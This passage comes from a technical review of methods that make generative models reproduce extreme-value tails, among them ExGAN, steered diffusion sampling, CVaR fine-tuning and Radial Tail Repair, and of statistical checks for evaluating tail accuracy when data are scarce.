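The generator ends in a tanh layer, so no point on a map can exceed the top of the rainfall scale. Most points are far below that limit, so a map's total rainfall can still exceed every total in the training data, but only through heavy rain over a wider area.

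### What the rainfall test measured

The test used days from January 2017 to August 2020 with more total rain than 95% of the training days. Bhatia and colleagues compared ExGAN with an ordinary GAN, keeping only its most extreme maps. They also tested the conditional GAN without the gradual shift. The reconstruction error measures how closely each generator can reproduce the test maps.

| | Fréchet distance | Reconstruction error |
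|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 0.041 | 0.029 |
| Conditional GAN, no shift | 0.049 | 0.017 |
| ExGAN | 0.024 | 0.017 |

Conditioning alone made the generator better at reproducing individual storms, but the set of storms it generated was no more realistic. A likely reason, given by Aly, Sharpanskykh and Hoekstra (2026) in *TailBooster*, is that asking a trained model for a rare case adds no examples of that case to its training data. They train separate autoencoders on the extreme flights in US airline records, without fitting a Pareto tail. Models trained on the resulting data predicted extreme arrival delays with 29–57% less error than models trained on ordinary synthetic data. This shows that the method represents observed extremes better, but it does not show that the method can extrapolate.

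ExGAN was also much faster than generating maps with an ordinary GAN and discarding the unsuitable ones. At the 1-in-100 level, the ordinary GAN took 7.6 seconds to produce 100 maps within 10% of the requested total, while ExGAN took 0.002 seconds. At the 1-in-1,000 level, the ordinary GAN produced no such maps in an hour. It should have produced thousands if its tail was correct, so either its tail was much too short or the requested total was too high.

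The test of ExGAN did not check the probabilities assigned to its maps. ExGAN generated maps for the 1-in-10,000 level, but the test period had only about 1,340 days, which would contain 0.13 days that extreme on average. The maps may look realistic and match the requested total even if that total is wrong for the stated probability.

### Steering a trained model

A user can also steer a trained diffusion model towards extremes while it generates. Sequential Monte Carlo runs many samples in parallel, repeatedly duplicating those heading towards the event and dropping others. It weights the samples so that the user can still recover the event's probability. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) tested this on a climate model. For extreme heat with a reference probability of about 1 in 100,000, estimates from steered sampling averaged 1.05 times the reference,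 with a spread of 0.13. Estimates from ordinary sampling averaged 2.57 times the reference, with a spread of 7.

*Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026) steers the cBottle model towards tropical cyclones and compares each sample's probability with and without steering. If steering makes a storm 50 times as likely, the user counts it as one-fiftieth of a storm.

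These methods sample rare events with less compute, but they still estimate the trained model's probabilities. Cherkaoui and colleagues point out that accurate sampling does not show that the model has the right tail. If the model generates a certain heatwave at a tenth of its true frequency, steering will estimate that wrong frequency very precisely.

### Moving generated points outwards

Gamage, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, correct the output directly by moving a batch of generated points in small steps to reduce a loss with two parts. The first is a divergence between the whole batch and the real sample, which they estimate with a neural network that they update at every step. The second penalises the squared difference between the average radius of the most extreme generated points and that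 of the most extreme real points. In finance, the average of the worst outcomes is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

The penalty pushes the most extreme generated points directly away from the origin, all at about the same speed. With the published settings, each step moves them by about a fifth of the remaining gap, so a gap of 100 would shrink to 80 and then to 64 if nothing else moved the points. The divergence is still necessary because very different distributions can have the same average.

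The penalty works best when it covers very few points. Gamage and colleagues tried several cut-offs on 5,000 points from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution. The overall error fell from 7.1 to 6.0 when the penalty covered the top 5%, and to 1.1 when it covered about the three largest radii. They therefore used the top three in all their experiments.

The correction was tested on the output of seven generators, including TTF, t-EDM and DLPM, across four datasets. The datasets included monthly returns of 25 stock portfolios and 20 years of daily flows at 64 river gauges in the Ohio basin. With the same settings throughout, overall errors fell by an average factor of 14.0 and tail errors by a factor of 9.8. All but one of the 56 measured errors fell; TTF's tail error on the Cauchy data rose from 0.138 to 0.149.

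The tail error is the average absolute log ratio of exceedance frequencies at 20 levels between the 95% and 99.9% quantiles. If no generated point exceeds a level, a small constant in the formula keeps the ratio finite. At the 99.9% quantile, the absolute log ratio is then about 16, which adds 0.8 to the average. The largest improvements may therefore partly reflect a few levels that no generated point had exceeded before.

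Gamage and colleagues also scored the output for the portfolios and rivers against the same data they had used to correct it, so a generator that copied those data would have had zero error.

### How far can it reach without a tail index?

The method needs no estimate of the tail index, so errors in that estimate cannot affect it. But it sets its target for the tail from the three largest observations, which are a poor basis for predicting more extreme values. For a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and 5,000 observations, the true average beyond the corresponding quantile is 82. In a typical sample the three largest values average only about 60, though in a few samples they average more than twice the true value. When α is 1 or less, as in the Cauchy test, the true average is infinite, so the target reflects only the sample.

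Gamage and colleagues prove that the error in estimating the target does not depend on the number of variables. However, their bound on this error contains the factor 1/(1 − p), where p is the quantile level. If three of N points lie above the cut-off, this factor is N/3, so the bound grows with the sample size.

Corrected points can still lie beyond the training range, because the penalty constrains only the average of the three largest radii. For example, generated radii of 50, 60 and 160 have the same average as real radii of 60, 70 and 140. If the generated batch is the same size as the real sample and the averages match, the largest generated radius can be at most three times the largest real one.

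The correction also leaves the tail index unchanged. Each step moves a point by a limited distance, however far out the point is, so the total movement over a finite number of steps is also limited. Adding a limited amount to a variable keeps a Gaussian-type tail Gaussian in type and doesn't change the index of a power-law tail.

For example, suppose the real radii are Pareto with α = 2, the generated ones are Pareto with α = 4, and both start at 1. Beyond the cut-off, the generated radii average 8.5 when they should average 82. Adding 73 to each of them corrects the average, but the one-in-a-million radius rises only from 32 to 105, and the true value is 1,000.

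Information from outside the sample could give a better target. In *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, Chang and Sapsis (2025) train a generator to match a prescribed distribution for one quantity, even when the training data contain no extremes. That distribution can come from a separate record or an assumed extreme value law, as Gamage and colleagues explain. Prescribing the distribution of total rainfall, for example, would not determine where the rain falls, since many maps have the same total.

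### Stretching the radius

Cherkaoui and colleagues do estimate a tail index. Their method, Radial Tail Repair, corrects the output of a finished model in three stages:

1. **Detect.** Find a radius u beyond which radius and direction appear independent, as regular variation implies far out. Do this for the real and the generated data, and use the larger of the two thresholds.
2. **Model.** Above u, fit a Pareto tail to the real radii and another to the generated ones, using the Hill estimator.
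3. **Repair.** Stretch each generated radius until its exceedance probability under the real fit equals its original one under the generated fit. Keep the direction unchanged.

Let π be the share of points beyond u. The repair turns a generated radius r into

T(r) = u · (π_real/π_gen)^(1/α_real) · (r/u)^(α_gen/α_real).

Suppose u = 10, 6% of the real radii and 5% of the generated ones exceed it, and the indices are 2 for the real data and 4 for the generated data. A generated radius of 20 becomes

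10 × (0.06/0.05)^(1/2) × 2^(4/2) = 10 × 1.095 × 4 ≈ 44.

The generator exceeds 20 with probability 0.05 × 2^(−4), or about 0.31%, and the real data exceed 44 with the same probability. The stretch grows with the radius:

| Generated radius | Generator exceeds it once in | Corrected radius |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 49 draws | 17 |
| 20 | 320 draws | 44 |
| 50 | 12,500 draws | 274 |
| 100 | 200,000 draws | 1,095 |

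This map changes the tail index, which a push by a fixed distance does not. In the earlier example, it would move the generator's one-in-a-million radius from 32 to the correct 1,000.

At u, the formula would make the radius jump from 10 to 11. Cherkaoui and colleagues avoid this jump by phasing in the correction between u and 1.25u. They also apply it only where it increases the radius, so it cannot shorten a tail that is too heavy.

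The result is sensitive to the estimated tail index of the real data. If 300 of 5,000 real radii exceed the threshold, a rough 95% interval for an estimated index of 2 is 1.77 to 2.23. Across that interval, a radius of 20 becomes 38 to 53, and a radius of 100 becomes about 680 to 2,000.

### What the repair achieved

Cherkaoui and colleagues tested the method on the synthetic, precipitation and wildfire data from their earlier benchmark. They used 5,000 real and 5,000 generated points to correct an ordinary diffusion model, which they ran with both random and deterministic steps. For the precipitation and wildfire data, the 5,000 real points came from the 25,000 used for training, so the correction needed no new data.

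On the synthetic data, the uncorrected models produced too few values beyond about the 99.99% quantile, and the repair greatly reduced this shortfall. The test required extrapolation, because 5,000 points contain on average only 0.05 values above the rarest level tested, 1 in 100,000. The reference sample of 5 million contained about 50. However, the data were generated with power-law tails, which the method assumes.

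The repair also substantially improved the tails for precipitation, where the rarest level was 1 in 1,000. A measure of the overall match between generated and real data hardly changed. It got worse on one of the synthetic sets, though it can change a lot when only a few extreme points move.

On the wildfire data, the corrected model generated the largest fires too often, whereas the uncorrected model had generated them too rarely. Cherkaoui and colleagues attribute this to treating an approximate power law as exact. The low threshold u may also have contributed. The method requires at least 300 points above u, so with 5,000 points it had to fit at least the top 6%. Using all 25,000 training points would have allowed a threshold at the top 1.2%.

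All these results come from one run per dataset. In the precipitation run, DLPM hardly differed from its zero-network control, although it had done much better on the eastern data in the earlier benchmark.

### Where a radial correction fails

The repair keeps every direction, so it cannot correct directions that the generator gets wrong. If a generator almost never produces floods at all five stations on the Danube at once, stretching its floods makes them larger but not more widespread. Cherkaoui and colleagues prove that the corrected data have the right tail index but keep the generator's limiting distribution of directions.

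Stretching the radius also multiplies every variable by the same factor. When a radius of 20 becomes 44, rainfall in every city is multiplied by 2.2, whether it was a downpour or a drizzle. This is appropriate if all the variables have the same tail index. Otherwise the heaviest-tailed variables largely determine the radius, and the lighter-tailed ones grow too much.

The detection stage can also choose a poor threshold. Each test compares only about 30 to 150 points, in up to 150 dimensions, so it can easily miss a dependence between radius and direction. Even if the two are independent, the radius may not follow a power law. For independent standard Gaussian variables, radius and direction are independent at every threshold, but the radius doesn't follow a power law. The test cannot find a threshold for data with a single variable, such as the wildfire data.

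The proof assumes that the generated radii also have a power-law tail, but an ordinary diffusion model has a Gaussian-type tail, and raising its radius to a fixed power does not produce a power law. The fitted tail index may also fail to reveal this mismatch. The earlier network matches a Pareto distribution with α = 2 up to the 99.87% quantile and then continues in a straight line, yet a Hill fit to the top 6% of its output gives an index of about 2.01. The map would therefore stretch the value 117 by only about 2%, when it should become 1,868.

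This second problem has a simple solution because large samples are easy to generate. A user could generate 100 million values and find that about 29 exceed 117. The Pareto fit to the real data then gives the level that real values exceed with the same probability. Only the real tail would have to be fitted and extrapolated.

### What each method requires

| | ExGAN | CVaR fine-tuning | Radial Tail Repair |
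|---|---|---|---|
| Training | ten rounds of GAN training, then a conditional GAN | a network updated at every step, for up to 20,000 steps | none |
| Real data that determine the tail | about 144 maps, plus generated ones | about the three largest radii | at least 300 radii |
| Assumption about the tail | generalised Pareto severity | none | Pareto radius, independent of direction |
| To generate more data | run the trained GAN | move a new batch of points | apply a formula to each point |

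The numbers of real observations are from the published tests. CVaR fine-tuning also uses the rest of the sample, through the divergence, so it can correct errors in direction that Radial Tail Repair does not correct. The two methods could be combined by fine-tuning a batch first and then stretching its radii, but neither paper tests this.

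## How can a tail be checked where data are scarce?

The most direct check is to count how many held-out values exceed a given level. If a value exceeds that level with probability p, N held-out values contain about Np exceedances, and the relative standard error of the count is about 1/√(Np). Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within about 20% therefore takes 25 exceedances, or 250,000 held-out values, which is almost 700 years of daily observations. Reducing the error to 10% takes a million values, or about four million if extremes arrive in clusters of four.

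Generating values is easier than collecting real ones, so the real data usually limit the precision of the check. In the benchmark by Cherkaoui and colleagues, the reference samples contain 50 to 100 values of each variable above the rarest level tested, so counting error in the reference data alone is 10–14%.

### Scores that miss the tail

Papers on generative models often use one number to summarise how closely generated data match real data. Diefenbacher and colleagues note that such scores can be insensitive to errors in a small region. Suppose a generator is perfect except that it never produces the top 0.1% of values. The table compares the effect of this error on three common scores with the sampling noise in each score.

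| Score | Effect of the missing values | Sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0.001 | two samples of 10,000 differ significantly only above 0.019 |
| Squared kernel discrepancy | at most 0.000002 | about 0.0008 between two perfect samples of 1,000 |
| Area under a classifier's ROC curve | 0.5005 instead of 0.5 | standard error of 0.004 with 10,000 values each |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Gu and colleagues recommend it for extreme data because it can detect large discrepancies in the tail. But the gap caused by a missing tail cannot be larger than the probability in that tail. If a model misses a tail that holds 0.1% of the probability, the gap is at most 0.001, and each sample would need about 3.7 million values for a gap of that size to be significant.

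The kernel discrepancy compares the average similarity of points within each sample with the average similarity of points between the samples. A common measure of similarity is exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), with γ set from the typical distance between reference points. Body and tail both contribute, but nearly all the points are in the body. A point far from all the others has almost zero similarity to them, so moving it ten times further away barely changes the discrepancy.

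The Wasserstein distance has the opposite problem. It averages the gaps between quantiles, so Gu and colleagues consider it well suited to extremes. But if the data have an infinite mean (α of 1 or less) and the generator has a finite one, the true distance is infinite. An estimate from a finite sample is still finite, but it tends to grow with the sample size. When α is only slightly above 1, the distance is finite, but a few observations can dominate the estimate.

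Moments are even more sensitive to outliers. Adding one value of 20 to 999 standard Gaussian values raises their sample kurtosis from about 3 to about 83. A generator could match that kurtosis by producing one similar outlier or miss it by producing none, so either result would be weak evidence about the generator's tail.

### From the training maximum to the tail index

A better approach is to run several checks that each test the tail directly. The simplest is to compare the fraction of generated values that exceed the training maximum with the 1/(n+1) benchmark. With a single training sample, this detects only gross faults, such as a hard limit at the maximum.

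The next check is to compare the quantiles of real and generated data on logarithmic axes. If the generated quantiles are 20% too low at every high level, the generator's scale is wrong but its tail index, ξ, may be right. A gap that widens steadily suggests a wrong index. If the generator has ξ = 0.4 and the data have ξ = 0.5, the ratio of generated to real quantiles falls by a further 21% each time the event becomes ten times rarer.

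A plot shows how well a model fits the far tail better than an average error does. In one experiment, Cherkaoui and colleagues average the squared difference between log quantiles over all levels above 95%. Levels above 99.9% make up only 2% of that range, so the average mostly reflects less extreme values.

The third check compares tail index estimates from the real and generated data, using the same fraction of each sample so that the bias from the threshold is similar. With 100 real exceedances, a Hill estimate of ξ = 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05. An estimate of 0.4 from the generated data is then only two standard errors lower, even if the generated sample is large enough to make its own error negligible. Yet that difference would halve the estimate of a level exceeded 1,000 times less often than the threshold.

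Because large samples are easy to generate, one can also repeat the Hill estimate at much higher thresholds. This would reveal that the earlier network continues a Pareto tail in a straight line, which a Hill fit to the top 6% of its output did not. Among three million generated values, about 95 exceed 72, and a Hill fit to those gives a ξ of about 0.12 instead of 0.5.

### Reading a tail-coverage error

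The tail-coverage error is the average absolute log ratio between generated and reference exceedance frequencies. Cherkaoui and colleagues compute it at 21 levels, from 1 in 10 down to the rarest, and add 10⁻¹² to both frequencies to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. When no generated value exceeds a level, this constant determines the size of the log ratio there. At the 1-in-100,000 level, the absolute log ratio is then about 16, whether the generator produced a thousand values or a million.

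Suppose 50 of 50,000 reference values exceed a level, but only 10 of 50,000 generated values do. The error is ln(50/10), or about 1.6. If the values are independent, the standard error of this log ratio is roughly

√(1/50 + 1/10) = 0.35.

A rough 95% interval for the log ratio is 0.9 to 2.3, so the reference data exceed the level between 2.5 and 10 times as often as the generator. The generator clearly undercovers the tail, but the interval is too wide to show precisely by how much. Generating five million values instead, with about 1,000 exceedances, would narrow the range for this factor to between 3.8 and 6.6. Generating more would hardly help, because the 50 reference exceedances would account for nearly all the remaining uncertainty.

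With five reference exceedances and one generated exceedance, the error would again be 1.6, but its standard error would be 1.1, so the interval would include zero.

Even a perfect generator has a positive tail-coverage error, because absolute differences between samples do not cancel when averaged. With 50 expected exceedances in each sample, the average error would be about 0.16. Cherkaoui and colleagues compare two halves of the reference sample as a baseline, and stress that it is not a confidence interval. Each half has only 25 expected exceedances, so the average baseline error would be about 0.23. A generator can therefore score slightly better than this baseline without being better than real data.

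The absolute value also doesn't show whether extremes are too frequent or too rare. In their work on Radial Tail Repair, Cherkaoui and colleagues also report a signed log ratio, which is negative when the generator produces too few extremes. Opposite errors can cancel when this signed ratio is averaged over variables. A generator that doubles the frequency of extremes for half the variables and halves it for the rest has an average signed log ratio of zero but an average absolute error of 0.69.

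### Testing joint extremes

Joint extremes need a separate test. One option is to compare χ(p), the chance that one variable is extreme given that another is, in the real and generated data. The thresholds should come from each sample's own quantiles, so that errors in the individual tails do not affect the comparison. If 59 of 100 real exceedances coincide with an exceedance of the other variable, χ is 0.59 with a standard error of about 0.05, so a generated value of 0.27 would be clearly too low.

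Repeating the test at several levels can show whether joint extremes become rarer in the data but not in the generator's output. However, 150 variables form 11,175 pairs, and if the errors were roughly Gaussian, about 30 of those pairs would differ by more than three standard errors by chance.

A test of one pair at a time can also miss how many variables are extreme together. Cherkaoui and colleagues therefore apply the tail-coverage error to the radius and to the largest variable in each data point. Suppose each of 150 variables exceeds its level once in 10,000 draws. At least one variable exceeds its level in 0.01% of draws if they always exceed together, but in 1.5% if they are independent. This measure also depends on the individual tails, so a good result could come from an error in those tails cancelling an error in the dependence between variables.

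In a time series, the same number of values beyond a threshold can form many short events or a few long ones. Jiang and colleagues define an event as an unbroken run of such values and record its start, end, peak and shape. Comparing the number and duration of events can reveal errors that a count of individual values would miss.

### Tail calibration for forecasts

A weather model issues a different distribution for each day, and usually only one outcome is available to test each distribution. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define two conditions that should hold as the threshold t rises:

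- **Occurrence.** The frequency of outcomes above t, divided by the average forecast probability of exceeding t, approaches 1.
- **Severity.** When the outcome Y exceeds t, its excess should look like a random draw from the forecast distribution of excesses. To test this, compute (F(Y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)), where F is that day's cumulative forecast distribution. Over many exceedances, the results should be uniform between 0 and 1.

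The severity condition converts excesses to probabilities because comparing excesses directly can be misleading. For Pareto tails with α = 2 and α = 4, the chances that a value above 1,000 also exceeds 1,001 are 99.8% and 99.6%, respectively. The two tails look almost identical in this comparison, although one index is twice the other.

Either condition can hold without the other. If a fixed forecast doubles every high exceedance probability, its distribution of excesses is still correct, so it satisfies severity but not occurrence. A simplified version of an example by Allen and colleagues satisfies occurrence but not severity. Suppose 1% of days are stormy, and rainfall is exponential with a mean of 10 mm on stormy days and 1 mm on other days. A forecaster knows this but not which days will be stormy, and issues the stormy forecast on a random 1% of days. The average forecast probability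 of exceeding 20 mm is correct. But nearly all such exceedances occur on stormy days, and on 99% of stormy days the forecast has a mean excess of 1 mm when the true mean excess is 10 mm.

Allen and colleagues prove that a generator with one fixed distribution is tail calibrated if it meets the occurrence condition, because correct probabilities of exceeding every high threshold also imply correct sizes for the exceedances. A signed log ratio near zero at every high threshold is therefore a finite-sample version of tail calibration. However, tail calibration is defined in the limit as the threshold rises, and data can only test a finite range of thresholds.

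Forecasts can satisfy both conditions overall and still be wrong every day. In another example by Allen and colleagues, the forecast exceedance probabilities are 50% too high on a random half of days and 50% too low on the rest. These errors cancel on average, and the excesses have the right distribution. Testing the two groups of forecasts separately would reveal the problem, but each group would have only half as many exceedances.

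A forecast can be calibrated overall but not in the tail, and vice versa. Allen and colleagues also prove that Brehmer and Strokorb's result on scoring rules still holds when several rules are used together. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training loss. This addresses the problem directly, but the penalty still has to be computed from the few exceedances in the training data.

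### Tests with a known tail

Simulating data from a known distribution avoids the shortage of reference values. The true exceedance probabilities can be calculated at any level, so only the generated sample adds counting error. Such a test can show whether a method recovers a certain kind of tail from a given number of observations, but not whether real data have that kind of tail.

The choice of distribution can also favour a method. A method that fits a Pareto tail should do well on Pareto data, so a fair test also needs distributions that violate its assumptions. Examples from earlier sections are the lognormal, which resembles a power law over a limited range, and the insurance data, where a rare kind of claim determines the far tail. The simulation should also have about as many variables and observations as the real data. If the interval for the estimated ξ is wide, it makes sense to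 repeat the test with values from both ends.

### Hiding the largest observations

With real data, one can train a model on a small random subset and test it on the rest, which will usually contain values above the training maximum. But this takes a lot of data. If the model is trained on n values, testing it at the level that one in n values exceeds requires 25n held-out values to get 25 exceedances, so the training set can be at most about 4% of the data. Success would show that the method extrapolates from a small sample, but using it on the full dataset assumes that it can also extrapolate to still higher values.

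The held-out values should also come from different events from the training values. Cherkaoui and colleagues split their precipitation data by hour at random, so a test hour can belong to the same storm as a training hour. Holding out whole months or years would reduce this overlap.

Another option is to remove every observation above some level from the training data. This guarantees that the test values lie outside the training range, but it changes the distribution. A generator that learned the remaining data perfectly would produce nothing above the cut-off, so a generator that fails this test might still extrapolate from an intact sample.

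Removing the largest values also biases a fitted tail. Suppose 10,000 observations follow a Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.5, and the tester removes the largest 100. A Hill estimate from the next 500 is typically about 0.32. The correction is to tell the method how many values are missing and that they all exceed the cut-off v. If S is the sum of log(X/u) over the k remaining values above the threshold u, and h values are hidden, the estimate becomes

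(S + h·log(v/u))/k.

In the example, this restores the average estimate to 0.5. The test then measures how well the method uses the tail assumption when it has no access to the largest values.

Hiding only the record leaves more data for training but provides a single test value. Because that value is the largest in its sample, it should be compared with the maxima of many generated samples of the original size. Suppose the data are Pareto with α = 2, there are 1,000 observations, and a generator has the correct 95% quantile but a tail with α = 4. The real record would exceed 95% of the generated maxima in about 80% of cases. If the generator had α = 3, this would happen in only about 40% of cases, so passing the test is weak evidence that the generator's α is right.

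None of these tests can detect a mechanism that has not yet produced an event in the full dataset. For that, an insurer would need outside information, such as claims from other companies or an engineering estimate of possible damage.

### Passing without learning

A generator can pass a tail test without learning from the data, because the test measures only how much probability lies in the tail. The zero-network control checks for this by removing the trained network. On synthetic data, t-EDM had almost the same tail-coverage error with and without the network.

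Two other simple baselines are useful for comparison. Drawing random rows from the training data reproduces the observed tails and dependence but never exceeds the training maximum. Drawing each variable independently from its own fitted tail can give low tail-coverage errors for individual variables, even beyond the training range, but loses all dependence between them. A trained generator should do better than the random rows on held-out extremes and better than the independent draws on joint extremes. It should also match the bulk of the data much better than its zero-network version does.

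### Repeating the training

The training sample can be unusual. For 1,000 observations from a Pareto distribution with α = 2, the maximum lies between 18 and 140 in 90% of samples. A generator whose largest outputs depend on the training maximum may look too light-tailed or too heavy-tailed, depending on the sample it was trained on.

Diefenbacher and colleagues explain that training several networks on the same data with different random seeds measures only the effect of the random start, whereas resampling the training data for each network also includes the uncertainty from the finite sample. Neither method reveals a flaw that all the networks share, such as an unsuitable architecture.

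Resampling usually means drawing n observations with replacement. Each resample has about a 63% chance of containing the original maximum but can never contain a larger value. The spread between models trained on these resamples may therefore understate how much the tail would vary with new data. To include larger maxima, one can draw some of the training sets from a distribution with a fitted generalised Pareto tail, although the result then depends on that fit.

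Each training set should go through the whole procedure again, including threshold selection, tail fitting and training. One can then report the median and range of the signed log ratio across the repetitions at each level. Even with 20 repetitions, the standard deviation is uncertain by about 16% if the results are roughly Gaussian, and the lowest and highest values are a rough guide to what another sample might give.
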